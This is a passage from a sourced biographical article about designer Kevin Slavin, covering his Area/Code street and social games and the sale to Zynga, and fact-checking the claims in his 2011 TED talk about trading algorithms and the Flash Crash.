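# Kevin Slavin: from advertising and city games to the MIT Media Lab and a public case about algorithms

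## Art school, advertising and the first city games, up to 2005

Kevin Slavin is a New York designer and entrepreneur who has worked in advertising, games and academic research. He and the game designer Frank Lantz founded Area/Code, a company that made games for streets, phones and television, and he later started the Playful Systems research group at the MIT Media Lab. He is best known for a 2011 TED talk on algorithms, the sets of steps that computers follow to reach a result. The Cooper Union's *Kevin Slavin* (2024) reports that the talk has had about 10 million views. By Slavin's own account, both the talk and the games grew out of the early 2000s, when he began to notice how phones and software were changing the way people used a city.

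Slavin studied sculpture at the Cooper Union, a New York college of art, architecture and engineering, and graduated with a Bachelor of Fine Arts in 1995, but his trade was advertising. NYU ITP's *Kevin Slavin*, a biography from the New York University programme where he later taught, describes twelve years in advertising, mainly for large technology clients, and recognition from the One Show, the Clios and the Art Directors Club. The Cooper Union's *Kevin Slavin*, which dates from his time on the college's board, lists the agencies DDB and TBWA\Chiat\Day and the roles of creative director and strategic planner (the person who works out whom an advertisement should reach and why they would care). The journal Issue also lists SS+K, the agency relevant to the games.

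None of these biographies gives dates for the jobs. Twelve years before the founding of Area/Code would be about 1993, before the degree, so either Slavin was already working in agencies as a student or the figure is approximate. He also made city-scale public art, which he showed at the Museum für Moderne Kunst in Frankfurt and the Design Museum in London. The biographies give no titles, dates or descriptions for these works, so it is unclear whether they led to his street games.

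### The Big Urban Game

Lantz also came to games from art school. He had trained as a painter, then made CD-ROM and web games at several New York studios. On the side, he designed simple social games that two or three hundred people could play at once. In the interview *Frank Lantz*, he recalls teaching a class at New York University called "big games", the name that Area/Code later used for its work. A big game is a large-scale game that people play in real places, such as city streets, often with phones or other networked devices.

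Definitions of big games differ on how much the technology matters. *Big Games with Big Goals* (Jenkins, 2007) quotes a working definition that requires mobile phones or similar devices to link the players. In a 2006 essay excerpted in *"Big games" and environmental space* (Nova, 2006), Lantz also counted games that use nothing more than chalk on the pavement, arguing that mobile computing had changed how people saw their surroundings whether or not a given game used it. Lantz's definition fits the history better, because the game that caught Slavin's attention hardly used phones.

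That was the Big Urban Game, which ran in Minneapolis and St. Paul from 3 to 7 September 2003. The Design Institute at the University of Minnesota commissioned it from Lantz, Katie Salen and Nicholas Fortugno, with money from the retailer Target. The day before play began, Janet Abrams, the institute's director, explained the rules to Cameron in *Using a B.U.G. to Promote Urban Design*. Walkers carried three inflatable pieces, one red, one yellow and one blue, from checkpoint to checkpoint across the two cities. The pieces were shaped like chess pawns and stood about 25 feet tall. They raced from different starting points to a common finish, and the one with the shortest total time won.

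The public chose each piece's path between checkpoints from two routes, A and B, which the designers had made equal in length but unequal in difficulty. To compare them, voters had to know about things a map did not show, such as hills, traffic lights or (Abrams's example) ducks crossing the road. Local newspapers printed the positions and the next pair of routes every morning, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Kevin Slavin*, and residents voted on a website or by calling a toll-free number that MPR's *Big Urban game* (2003) published on the first day.

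People could also help a colour by turning up in person. At the end of each day's run, they gathered around the pieces to roll giant inflatable dice, and the colour that drew the most participants earned a "speed boost", a deduction from its time. Boing Boing's *Big Urban Game* (2003) describes this rule, repeats reports that pets counted towards the total, and gives the size of the board as 108 square miles.

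Abrams wanted a mass audience to talk about the designed environment, and the website included questions about it for people who had voted. But when Cameron asked how the game would help residents appreciate design, Abrams answered, "We'll find out." In 2007, Slavin told The Austin Chronicle that the game was "a watershed moment for what games could do" and that he had then hired Lantz to create a game for an advertising agency.

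### ConQwest

The agency, SS+K, was working for Qwest, a Denver phone company that wanted to reach teenagers. Communication Arts credits Slavin as executive producer of the resulting game, ConQwest. Lantz designed the gameplay with help from Mattia Romeo, and Dennis Crowley built the system that handled the codes.

Those codes were semacodes, square grids of black and white cells that a camera phone can read, similar to QR codes. A semacode stores information both across and down, so it fits more into a small sticker than an ordinary barcode, which stores information in one direction only. The Pioneer Press's *Teens test computer's new wave* (2004) reported on the morning of the first game that Simon Woodside, a Canadian developer, had come up with the system only in March 2004.

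Two sets of rules survive. The shorter is from the 2004 edition, which visited Minneapolis, Denver, Seattle, Salt Lake City and Phoenix between 9 October and 7 November. Another edition followed in 2005. The longer set is a full, undated rulebook, probably also from 2004, since it matches the Seattle game described in the Seattle Times article *High-tech hunt nets a $5,000 prize* (Vinh, 2004), including the 25-student teams, the radio sets and the bighorn sheep. The main difference is that the short version counts treasure in points and the rulebook counts it in dollars.

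Five high schools competed in each city. Every team had an inflatable animal as its totem. Five "movers" carried the totem, while up to twenty "searchers" hunted for codes. The organisers had divided downtown into eight zones, each with a base. A team could collect treasure in a zone only while its totem stood on that zone's base, and only one team could hold a base at a time.

A searcher who spotted a code photographed it and sent the picture to the game's headquarters. Headquarters decoded it, checked that the team controlled the zone and had not already claimed that code, and texted back the value. The reply could take a minute or more, and a crooked or shadowed photograph might not decode. The movers reported their position the same way, by photographing an entry code when they reached a base and an exit code when they left.

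This makes ConQwest a location-based game, one in which a player's physical position affects play. Such games can use GPS or WiFi to determine position, but ConQwest used scanned codes, and players had to be in front of a sticker to score. Crikey also classes the Big Urban Game as location-based, which is a stretch if the voters are the players, since they could take part from home.

The first team to reach 5,000 won. The rulebook put forty ordinary codes in each zone, worth between 30 and 75 apiece, and a "super-treasure", worth 350 in the 2004 rules. Even if every ordinary code had carried the top value, a zone would have held only 3,350. To win, a team therefore had to scan out of its base and move its totem to another, and its searchers could collect nothing until the totem arrived.

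The clue to the super-treasure gave teams a reason to stay at their base instead. It appeared a few letters at a time, with more every six minutes that a team stayed put, and leaving the base reset the clock to zero. In the rulebook's example, a team that has held its base for 24 minutes can make out that it should ask for the "Vision Quest" video at Blockbuster.

Teams could also fight over a base, which was the cleverest part of the design. Challenger and defender each made a secret bid from the treasure they had already collected. The higher bid took the base, with ties going to the defender, but the two sides then swapped bids whatever the result. If the challenger bid 150 and the defender 100, the challenger took the base and ended up 50 poorer, while the defender had to leave but ended up 50 richer. The winner therefore lost only the difference between the bids. A bid of zero was legal,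 as the rulebook noted with a winking emoticon, so a defender who was ready to move on did best by bidding nothing and collecting the challenger's whole bid.

In Seattle, more than 120 students ran around downtown for three hours, looking for about 300 codes on poles, newspaper boxes and storefronts. Newport High School, whose totem was a 60-pound inflatable sheep, won despite phone trouble at its first stop. One of its players, a cross-country runner, told Vinh that he had found 35 codes himself. At 30 to 75 points each, those would be worth roughly a fifth to a half of the winning score. Passers-by did not know what was happening, and one asked whether the students had kidnapped a school's mascot.

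Romeo noticed a subtler effect on the players, and described it in the documentary that Jenkins wrote about. Because the stickers were all a certain size, players stopped seeing shops and restaurants and began to see surfaces where a sticker would fit, such as a lamppost with the right sort of gap in it. Lantz wanted this effect. He told Ruberg (2006), in *Big Reality*, that he admired the way skateboarders look at a city and wanted games to flip players' perspective in a similar way. Romeo's account is a designer's impression from watching, not a survey of the students, but it is plausible because the scoring rewarded people for looking at street furniture.

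Qwest spent modestly on prizes. In each city, the winning school received $5,000 and a concert by the band Yellowcard, and the other four schools received $2,000 each, for a total of $13,000 in cash. It is less clear what the company gained. In Communication Arts, the agency team wrote that the game "sold a lot of phones" and won free time on local newscasts in ten western cities, a count that presumably includes the 2005 edition. The team gave no sales figures and had an interest in presenting its own campaign as a success. The publicity is better documented than the sales, since both the Seattle and St. Paul papers ran long articles. Lantz told Ruberg that a big game happens in public, so the players become a medium and advertise to everyone who sees them. He added that none of it would have worked if the students had not cared about winning.

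The Cooper Union credits Area/Code with the first use of a QR code in North America. If that refers to ConQwest, it is inaccurate, because the 2004 game used semacodes and was an SS+K production. ConQwest may not have been the first use of semacodes either, since Woodside told the Pioneer Press about an earlier demonstration in Orlando, for tracking cattle. The article's narrower claim that Qwest was the first American phone company to use semacodes is safer.

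### "Software for cities"

In a 2011 interview with Rob Walker for Design Observer, Slavin also traced the company to an anti-war demonstration in Manhattan in "maybe 2002". Protesters had joined hands across Broadway at Prince Street and stopped the traffic. Slavin expected it to end badly, but the protesters looked at one another, dropped hands, took off a layer of clothing and vanished into the crowd. The police arrived two minutes later and found nothing to break up. Slavin realised that the protesters had all been wearing earpieces, and concluded that they were on a better network than the police.

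Slavin told the story about nine years later and inferred the network from what he could see on the street, so his account is weak evidence of how the protest was organised. But it strongly suggests that he was interested in how a system no bystander could see had changed what a group of people could do on an ordinary corner. He told Walker that Area/Code grew out of curiosity about how such technologies affect the way individuals deal with the world and how cities were reshaping themselves around software. The company first described itself as "software for cities", by which he meant entertainment software. In the essay that Nova excerpted, Lantz similarly described big games as "human-powered software for cities".

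Slavin and Lantz remember the start of their partnership differently. Slavin says he saw the Big Urban Game and hired Lantz for ConQwest. In *Frank Lantz*, Lantz doesn't mention ConQwest. He says that publicity for the Big Urban Game and for Pac-Manhattan, a life-size Pac-Man that his students staged on the streets of New York, led him to Slavin, who proposed a company on the spot and thought he could line up big projects to pay for it. The two accounts are largely compatible if Lantz was remembering the job and the business proposal as one event. In both, Lantz knew how to design the games, and Slavin, after years in agencies, knew who might pay for them. Selling the work was not easy. Slavin recalled that when he pitched augmented reality, which lays digital information over a view of the real world, to agencies in 2004, they didn't understand it at all.

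The name Area/Code combined the two parts of the idea, physical space and the digital systems on top of it. Sources disagree about when the company was founded. Slavin told Walker that it started in 2004. NYU ITP, the Cooper Union's trustee biography and *Frank Lantz*, the biography on Lantz's own website, all give 2005. The Cooper Union's 2024 announcement gives 2003, which is hard to reconcile with Slavin hiring Lantz for an agency job that reached the streets in October 2004. The partnership most likely dates from ConQwest and the company itself from the following year.

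## Area/Code: its games and its sale to Zynga, 2005 to 2011

Area/Code's income came from clients who commissioned it to design and build games, usually to promote something else. Mediamatic's *Kevin Slavin*, a speaker's biography, lists clients including Nokia, Nike, Puma, the broadcasters CBS, MTV, Discovery and A&E, the games publisher EA and the UK's Department for Transport. NYU ITP adds JWT and BBDO, agencies in the advertising trade Slavin had just left. Lantz put the staff at about six to eight people, according to *NYU 9th Floor Talks* (2012), a write-up of his talk on the student blog Theory Fighter. Dennis Crowley, who had built the code system for ConQwest, joined in 2007 after his company Dodgeball fared badly under Google, and later founded Foursquare.

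Lantz told Ruberg in 2006 that sponsors liked these games because they reached people who had stopped watching television. But the studio told CBS it could not guarantee more viewers for a programme, only something quirky that would engage a lot of people. Lantz also hoped to sell big games directly to players, by subscription or by the session, but most of the studio's known work had a sponsor.

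Slavin was managing director and Lantz creative director, which fits Lantz's memory that Slavin had offered to find the projects. It is less clear how much Slavin designed. The Austin Chronicle credited both men with inventing the games, and a conference notice on Serious Games Market (2009) called them both "principals and designers". But the detailed accounts of how the games came to work are from Lantz, who mentions only one colleague in them, the lead programmer Kevin Cancienne, and doesn't credit Slavin with any particular rule. Most likely, Slavin won the clients and contributed to the ideas, while Lantz and a few colleagues did the design.

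### Pirates and sharks

Area/Code's first games were played on city streets. The studio designed Crossroads for a 2006 exhibition at the Van Alen Institute in New York. Two players with GPS phones raced to capture intersections by running through them. A third character, Baron Samedi, existed only on the phone's map, where he wandered at random and stole points from anyone he touched. Slavin told The Austin Chronicle that players ended up running down Hudson Street "being pursued by an invisible creature".

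Plundr was a pirate game for laptops in which players bought, sold and fought for goods. The software used WiFi signals to locate the laptop, and the location determined which islands the player found, what goods cost there and which ships were waiting to fight. To reach a new market, a player had to carry the laptop somewhere else, but didn't have to run. By June 2007, the studio had adapted the game for the Nintendo DS, a handheld console, and SPOnG's *First Location-based DS Game Unveiled at 'Where 2.0'* reported it as the first location-based game for the console. The reports don't name a sponsor or give the number of players. Since the studio offered a trial version on its own website, Plundr may have been an attempt at the direct sales Lantz had talked about.

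Sharkrunners, from the summer of 2007, used animals' positions instead of the player's. It promoted the twentieth anniversary of the Discovery Channel's annual Shark Week. IFTF's *Shark Sensor Data Feeds Hybrid Reality Science Game* reports that marine biologists had tagged sharks off California and that data from the tags moved the sharks in the game. Each player ran a research ship. According to MoMA, the New York museum, the player picked a research agenda, a crew and a home port, then set a course to intercept a shark. The ships travelled at a realistic speed and the sharks moved in real time, so an encounter could come at any hour.

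When one did, the game sent an e-mail or text message, and the player had three hours to choose how to collect data. Sending down divers could bring in research money or get someone bitten. The money paid for better boats and equipment or more crew, which improved the odds of getting data and of everyone surviving (Boing Boing, 2007). The Boing Boing writer's first encounter earned $2,200 in play money. Norman (2007), in *Sharkrunners*, admitted to being "completely addicted" and had made more than $300,000 from the game's six sharks. Both were keen players, and neither post gives the number of other players. The design was new because the studio could set the prices and the risks but could not control where the sharks went.

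### Television and Facebook

By then Area/Code was describing much of its work as cross-media games, meaning games tied to another medium such as television. In *Frank Lantz*, Lantz describes one for The Sopranos. Players collected pieces representing things in the series and arranged them on a board before an episode. During the broadcast, a piece lit up when its subject appeared on screen, and pieces next to each other scored extra, so arranging them well meant predicting the plot. Another, for MTV's The Hills, was a chat room in which a remark grew larger as people clicked on it, and the most popular remarks appeared on television.

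Parking Wars was the most successful of the sponsored games. A&E commissioned it in 2008 to promote a reality series about traffic wardens, and it ran on Facebook. Players bought cars and parked them on their friends' streets, with a bonus for parking illegally, according to Adweek's *Parking Wars 2 Puts Majesco on the Sequel Bandwagon*. A friend who noticed could write a ticket, so it helped to know which friends weren't paying attention.

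Lantz told a conference that the team had designed Parking Wars to be played for five minutes twice a day. Some people played much more. Carless (2008), reporting the talk, repeated Lantz's joke about a player who complained of running out of things to do after playing all day for six weeks. The developers had to devise harder challenges. About 400,000 people signed up in two months. Mediamatic's biography adds that the game served more than a billion pages in 2008, or about 2.7 million a day. That number presumably came from the company, but it is at least consistent with players returning often. These figures don't show whether players went on to watch the programme. Adweek's *Zynga Buys "CSI* later praised the game for showing advertisers how to use Facebook "without being obnoxious".

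### Code of Everand

The Department for Transport wanted to change how children behaved near roads. Its research had found that most children aged 10 to 12 knew the theory of road safety but did not put it into practice, and that they began to travel alone at about age 11. In 2008, traffic killed 17 pedestrians aged 10 to 12 in Britain and injured more than 2,500, according to the department's press release on WiredGov, *New online game to help tackle child road deaths* (2009).

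The department launched Code of Everand on 19 November 2009, after more than two years of work. It was a free MMO (massively multiplayer online game), in which many people play in the same virtual world. Players were "Pathfinders" in a fantasy country crossed by "spirit channels" full of dangerous creatures. To cross a channel, a player had to look around in first person for threats, then fight them in turns with magic. Concentration Points helped to defeat them. Between crossings, players could go on quests and spend money on clothes, armour and weapons. Serious Games Market described the channels as an ingenious device, because role-playing games already interrupt journeys with random fights and Area/Code had turned those fights into road crossings. The department also said that the hazards drew on real road data, which it called a "world first", but did not explain how.

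In January 2011, the blogger Simon Dickson obtained the cost through a freedom of information request. The department had spent £2,785,695 and the game had 170,000 registered users, or about £16 per user. GamesIndustry.biz's *UK government spent £2.8m on road safety MMO* reported that registrations had peaked at 54,000 in March 2010 and dropped to 6,500 the next month. MCV's *Transport Dept ‘spends £2.8m on social flop’* reported that they later settled at around 2,000 a month, and gave figures of fewer than 600 Facebook friends and 82 Twitter followers. If most of the money went to Area/Code, as MCV reported, the contract was worth up to about £700,000 a year for four years, a very large account for a small studio.

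The press had other complaints. Caoili (2011), in *UK Government Spent $4.4M On Overlooked Educational MMO*, wrote that the department had almost cancelled the project twice and that everyone there who had commissioned it had left by the launch. MCV's *More US studios than UK pitched on £3m DfT game* reported that only three studios had bid, two of them American, which raised suspicions that few British developers had heard about the contract. The department answered that it had followed government guidelines and chosen the proposal that best met its brief. In PC Gamer's *UK government funds road safety MMO*, a tester had learned only to look both ways, which was the game's lesson, and then to set a deadly trap for monsters.

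A formal evaluation for the department, however, found positive results (Dunwell, Christmas and de Freitas, *Code of Everand*, 2012). A later conference paper, *A game-based learning approach to road safety* (Dunwell, De Freitas and colleagues, 2014), gives more informative figures. It covers 99,683 players, 88 per cent of them in the UK, who had logged in 315,882 times. The mean playing time was 93 minutes and the median was 31, so a minority played for hours while half played for about half an hour or less in total. According to the paper, this is still longer than the contact time of most web content, which is a reasonable defence of the game as a way of holding children's attention. But playing time cannot show that anyone crossed a road more carefully, and if those 99,683 were all the people who really played, the cost per player was closer to £28.

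### Chain Factor and Drop7

Area/Code's best-known game began as part of a commission from CBS, which wanted an alternate reality game (ARG) for Numb3rs, a crime series about a mathematician. An ARG is a mystery that players solve together from clues in real places and media, such as websites, posters and telephone calls. Lantz recalled that CBS did not really know what one was. He thought most ARGs were close to unplayable for anyone who had not followed them from the start and gave players little sense of progress. The studio therefore built its game, Chain Factor, around one simple puzzle that anyone could enjoy.

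Cancienne was supposed to program a new prototype every day for 30 days. The team tried the puzzle on paper for about ten minutes, built one digital version, found that it was already fun and stopped there.

The writers of Numb3rs happened to be planning an episode about ARGs. Area/Code helped with it and suggested presenting one of its characters, a villainous game designer called Spectre, as the puzzle's supposed author. After the broadcast in late 2007, people could play Spectre's game on a real website. ARGNet's *All Things Must Come to a Close* reported that 36 keys to special powers were hidden in advertising. The powers helped players score more, and high scores set off apparent error messages that revealed the story. Game Developer, covering a conference talk by Lantz, noted that people who just liked the puzzle were uncovering much of the plot, which made them useful to the players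 solving the mystery. When a shopping mall failed to show one of the clues, the studio posted a faked video of it on a forum.

In the story, Spectre was using the players' moves to solve a huge mathematical problem whose answer would let Spectre crash the world economy. Lantz traced the plot to ant colony optimisation, a way of solving problems with many simple agents that follow one another's trails, and to the computer scientist Luis von Ahn, whose games got people to do useful work as they played. The plot is also close to the subject Slavin later became known for, hidden mathematics in financial markets, but no account of Chain Factor mentions a contribution from him.

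The game ran for four months. It did little for the programme as a tie-in, since Lantz admitted that fans of Numb3rs and players of Chain Factor were mostly different people. In 2009 the studio released the puzzle for the iPhone as Drop7, with the same mechanics but new code and artwork. Lantz and Cancienne are credited with the design. Slavin was running the company at the time, but his part in the decision to release Drop7 is unknown.

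Drop7 is played on a seven-by-seven grid. On each turn the player chooses a column and drops in a disc, which falls as far as it can. Most discs carry a number from 1 to 7. A disc disappears when its number equals the number of discs, including itself, in an unbroken line across its row or up its column. A 7 therefore disappears only in a full row or column, and a 1 only when it has no neighbour on either side or is alone in its column.

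When a disc disappears, any discs above it fall. This changes the lengths of rows and columns, so other discs may match and disappear too. Suppose that the first column holds two 3s, the second holds a single 5, and the rest of the grid is empty. No disc disappears yet, because no line is three or five discs long. The player then drops a 2 into the third column. The bottom row now has three discs, so the lower 3 disappears. The upper 3 falls into its place, completing the row of three again, so it disappears too. The 5 and the 2 now form a row of two, so the 2 disappears and only the 5 remains.

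Some discs are blank. A blank takes a hit whenever a disc next to it disappears, and the second hit turns it into a numbered disc. After a certain number of turns, a row of blanks rises from the bottom and lifts everything above it. The game ends when the grid overflows or has no space left. There is no clock, so players can think as long as they like about what a drop will set off. Lantz called it the kind of game Area/Code "would never make", since it involved no street, television programme or live data. He suspected that the team had secretly been hungry to make something small.

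### The sale to Zynga

Parking Wars had also led the studio further into Facebook games. It made one based on Spore for EA and CSI: Crime City for Ubisoft. Lantz described this work as an experiment to see whether a good game could win over the millions of people playing Facebook games that he considered pretty terrible. Zynga, the maker of FarmVille, dominated the field with more than 225 million players a month.

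Zynga bought Area/Code in January 2011 for an undisclosed sum. MCV's *Zynga acquires Area/Code* counted it as Zynga's ninth acquisition in eight months. The studio became Zynga New York, which Segall, in *Zynga opens New York office*, described as the company's first office in the city. Lantz stayed as creative director and Demetri Detsaridis as general manager. In an announcement quoted in PocketGamer.biz's *Zynga buys Drop7 developer Area/Code, becomes Zygna New York*, the studio said the main reason was that "we want to make great games on a large scale". It wanted social games to be deeper and more interesting, and thought its best chance was with the biggest company in the business. Lantz later said the idea had been to "hold our nose" and become Zynga's research and development department.

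Slavin did not go with them. According to the announcement, he "remains nearby but focused on other new ventures", wording that MCV called careful. He may already have stepped back from daily management, since a NEXT conference biography from after the sale lists him as Area/Code's chairman and Detsaridis was already general manager. No source shows whether he opposed the sale or preferred to do something else.

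Lantz said the research and development plan "didn't really work out", and he moved towards teaching at New York University, where he became director of the Game Center. The studio's sequel, Parking Wars 2, had only 1,683 daily users in its launch week in 2011. Drop7 did better under Zynga, and in October 2013 the games magazine Edge gave it a retrospective ten out of ten, a score the magazine had given to only 23 games in twenty years.

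Slavin had started two other companies while Area/Code was still independent. He co-founded AFK Labs in 2008 to design "responsive environments", spaces that use sensors to react to the people in them. According to a biography from Arts at MIT, AFK Labs created an environment for what was then the largest and densest sensor mesh in the world, but the biography does not include where it was or who paid for it. In 2010 he co-founded Starling, a "co-viewing" platform for people watching the same broadcast, which grew more obviously out of the games for The Sopranos and The Hills. Its partners were MTV, the producer Fremantle, and the agencies JWT and BBH. Starling was still in beta testing after Zynga bought Area/Code.

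## How Slavin came to speak about algorithms, 2005 to 2015

Slavin became interested in algorithms through finance, around the time he and Lantz were starting Area/Code. He told Walker in October 2011 that in 2005 he had met an Israeli who worked in algorithmic trading, in which software buys and sells securities and decides the timing, size and price of orders. The trader said that other algorithms were attacking his firm's, which sounded to Slavin like science fiction. Slavin was most interested in the effect on cities. A firm with a faster connection could act on a price before its rivals, so the layout of the network was starting to determine what people did with buildings.

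Slavin gave an early version of the talk in January 2010 at a Microsoft Research symposium whose theme was "the city as canvas". He drew on the history of war, finance and communications, and asked who got to paint the canvas. Two weeks later, one of his students at New York University told him that the student's father had quit his job as a radio DJ in a small town in Maine after the station manager handed him a printout of songs that a computer had picked from sales figures. Slavin concluded that finance was only the most visible case of this thinking, and he began to notice it in film recommendations, elevators and even the pricing of wine. He built a new presentation for Lift, a conference in Geneva, and cut it down for TEDGlobal in July 2011, six months after Zynga bought Area/Code.

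Slavin told a different story in his 2011 TED talk, *How algorithms shape our world*. He credited a Hungarian physicist he had sat next to on a transatlantic flight "a couple of years ago", who had worked on detecting stealth aircraft during the Cold War and then gone to Wall Street. Both meetings may well have happened, and the physicist makes a better opening because he had worked in both of the fields Slavin goes on to compare. But Slavin described him as about his own age. If Slavin left college in 1995 at the usual age, the physicist would have been very young for a Cold War scientist, so some details may have changed in the telling.

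### The longer version in Geneva

A blogger's live notes from Lift, published as *Lift11* with a warning that they might contain errors, show a looser and odder talk than the TED version. Slavin grouped the problems with algorithms under opacity, inscrutability and something "darker" to do with astrology, which the blogger admitted not understanding. He showed a program that designed cars by trial and error and eventually put the wheels at the bottom, but reached that design in a way no engineer would. He also described Corewar, a game in which programmers set their programs against one another, and said it was no more abstract than a pension in the stock market.

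He also talked about films. Netflix's recommendation system, Cinematch, had a root-mean-square error of 0.9525, so its predicted ratings were typically off by nearly one star. People who rate the same film twice, a month apart, are apparently about as inconsistent. Slavin worried that if studios used such predictions to decide what to make, films would drift towards the average and become a "monoculture".

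The Geneva talk also included some grounds for hope, which Slavin left out of his TED talk. In finance, large investors had started to trade in "dark pools", private venues away from the algorithms that searched for their orders, and he wondered what a dark pool for Hollywood or music would look like. He doubted that publishing algorithms would help much, since they are hard to understand. He thought people needed "systems literacy", and that games were pretty good at providing it.

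The notes contain no evidence for that last claim, and it was convenient for Slavin as the co-founder of a games company. It is plausible for a game like Drop7, where players do badly until they learn how one disc's disappearance sets off others. It is much less clear whether learning this helps anyone understand a stock market.

### The argument at TEDGlobal

Slavin opened with a photograph of Argentine mountains that the artist Michael Najjar had digitally reshaped to follow the Dow Jones share index. He said mathematics, which people had derived from the world, was now starting to shape it. He described algorithms as "the math that computers use to decide stuff".

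Then he turned to stealth aircraft. A large plane cannot vanish from radar, but it can look like a lot of small things, such as a flock of birds, and a radar that reported every flock would be useless. The physicist's team had got round this by looking for electronic signals, since anything that looked like a flock of birds but was transmitting was probably an American plane.

An investor with a million shares to sell has a problem similar to the air force's. Selling them all at once would tip off everyone else, so the investor uses software to break the order into small pieces. Other software looks for the pieces and works out what the investor is doing. Slavin asked the audience to picture algorithms that hide and algorithms that hunt for them, and said that these made up 70 per cent of the US stock market.

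Slavin's example of what could go wrong was the Flash Crash, the sudden fall and recovery of US share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. He said that nobody had ordered it, that nobody could agree on what had happened, and that people were now writing things they could no longer read. The company Nanex searched market data for traces of individual algorithms and gave them names such as the Knife and the Carnival. One of them, the Boston Shuffler, issued 1,250 quotes in two seconds, raising its asking price by a dollar, a penny at a time, and then dropping it back in one step.

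Slavin then argued that the same thing was happening outside finance. Two pricing programs had driven the price of a book about flies to $23.6 million on Amazon. Netflix's algorithm determined 60 per cent of the films people rented, and a British company, Epagogix, estimated a film's takings from its script. If algorithms like these crashed, he asked, how would anyone know? He also described elevators whose passengers choose their floor in the lobby. Software assigns each passenger to a car, and the only button inside is marked "Stop", which makes some people panic.

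Slavin ended the talk with the physical effects of algorithms. An architect in Frankfurt was stripping a skyscraper to make room for servers, and firms in New York were doing the same to buildings near the Carrier Hotel, where the internet's cables enter the city. The company Spread Networks had dug an 825-mile trench from New York to Chicago for a faster cable. Slavin showed a map by MIT mathematicians of the best places to put trading servers, many of them in the ocean. He concluded that nature and people had always shaped the landscape together, but that algorithms were now a third force, which people would have to understand as a kind of nature.

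### How well the claims hold up

The 70 per cent figure probably came from the research firm TABB Group. Global Custodian's *New TABB Group Research On High-Frequency Trading* reported that TABB had lowered its estimate of high-frequency trading, which depends on extremely fast orders, from 73 to 70 per cent of US share volume. A 2011 newsletter from the consultancy Brattle put the share at over 70 per cent of exchange volume, but also cited a TABB estimate of 56 per cent by value for 2010.

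Slavin's 70 per cent figure was reasonable, but he applied it to the wrong thing. Two months before the TED talk, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie had explained the main kinds of trading software in the London Review of Books. Some programs hide large orders and others search for them, a practice known as "algo-sniffing". But much of the fastest trading is market-making, in which a program constantly offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Slavin also called the 70 per cent a share of "your pension", which confuses trading with ownership, since fast traders can trade the same shares repeatedly in a day while a pension fund keeps its own. Pension funds had probably gained from automation overall. According to MacKenzie, the gap between buying and selling prices had sometimes been as wide as 25 cents twenty years earlier and by then was often a single cent.

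Slavin's claim that nobody could agree on what had happened in the Flash Crash is a more serious problem. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, had published a 104-page report on the crash nine months earlier, on 30 September 2010. ThinkAdvisor (2010) reported the SEC chair's statement that the report "identifies what happened", and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) summarised its findings for a general audience.

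According to the report, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, but at about 2:41 they began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and the program was designed to sell more when volume rose.

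At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But the trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many trading systems shut down automatically, and people pressed the red stop buttons on others. So many orders disappeared that Accenture's shares traded at one cent and Sotheby's at $99,999.99.

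Slavin was wrong to present the red button as all that anyone had left, because an automatic pause had stopped the fall in the futures. Pressing the button also made things worse for some shares. He overstated the fall too, saying that nine per cent of the market had disappeared in five minutes, while MacKenzie put it at about six per cent. Slavin's figure is probably the Dow's drop from the previous day's close.

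MacKenzie wrote that most market participants seemed to find the official account of the crash broadly correct, though some disputed parts of it, and later findings added to it. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash*, a paper first circulated in 2010 and revised in 2014, that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading aggressively ahead of slower participants.

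In 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing and alleged that he had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them. Sarao later admitted to manipulating the E-Mini market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC (2016). His effect on the crash is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed".

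This error weakens Slavin's argument, because the crash was his main evidence that people could no longer read what they had written. The crash still supports a weaker version of the argument, since large teams of investigators needed about five months to explain some twenty minutes of trading, and regulators took almost five years to charge Sarao. MacKenzie made a more careful case for concern, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow. He argued that systems are dangerous when they are so complex that people need time to work out what has gone wrong, and so tightly connected that people don't have that time.

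The price of the book about flies is a better example of missing supervision than of unreadable code. The biologist Michael Eisen had explained it in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Two outside sellers were each offering a new copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. About once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and several hours later the second raised its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't have the book and wanted enough of a margin to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered it.

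Each rule makes some sense on its own, but together they multiplied the prices by about 1.268 every round. The more expensive copy rose from about $2.2 million to a peak of $23.7 million in ten rounds, while a used copy was available for $35.54. The rise took more than a week, not the "few hours" Slavin gave in his talk. The longer time supports his point about oversight, since nobody at either company stepped in until 19 April, when the first seller's price fell to $106.23. But Eisen worked out both rules by reloading a web page, so these algorithms were readable.

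Slavin said that the trench let an algorithm close a deal "three microseconds faster", which understated the saving by a factor of about a thousand. Converge Digest's *Spread Networks Delivers 13.3ms Latency for NYC-Chicago Trading* (2010) gave the new round trip as 13.33 milliseconds, and MacKenzie put the fastest older route he knew of at about 16 milliseconds. If both are round-trip times, as seems likely, the cable saved nearly three milliseconds. Slavin's other figure for the cable, "37 times faster than you can click a mouse", was right, given his assumption that a click takes half a second. The error makes the project sound more absurd than it was, since light covers only about 600 metres of cable in three microseconds. It doesn't damage his argument, because Spread Networks did dig the trench for speed.

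Slavin's claim about hollowed-out buildings is less convincing. High-speed trading was certainly changing buildings, but the clearest example was a plain brick warehouse in New Jersey. By 2011 the computers that matched orders for the New York Stock Exchange were in a data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey, about 30 miles from downtown Manhattan. A server near the Carrier Hotel might be close to the internet, but it was far from the exchange's computers. Traders who needed the greatest speed paid as much as $10,000 a month for a single rack in the Mahwah data centre.

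### "Kind of dumb"

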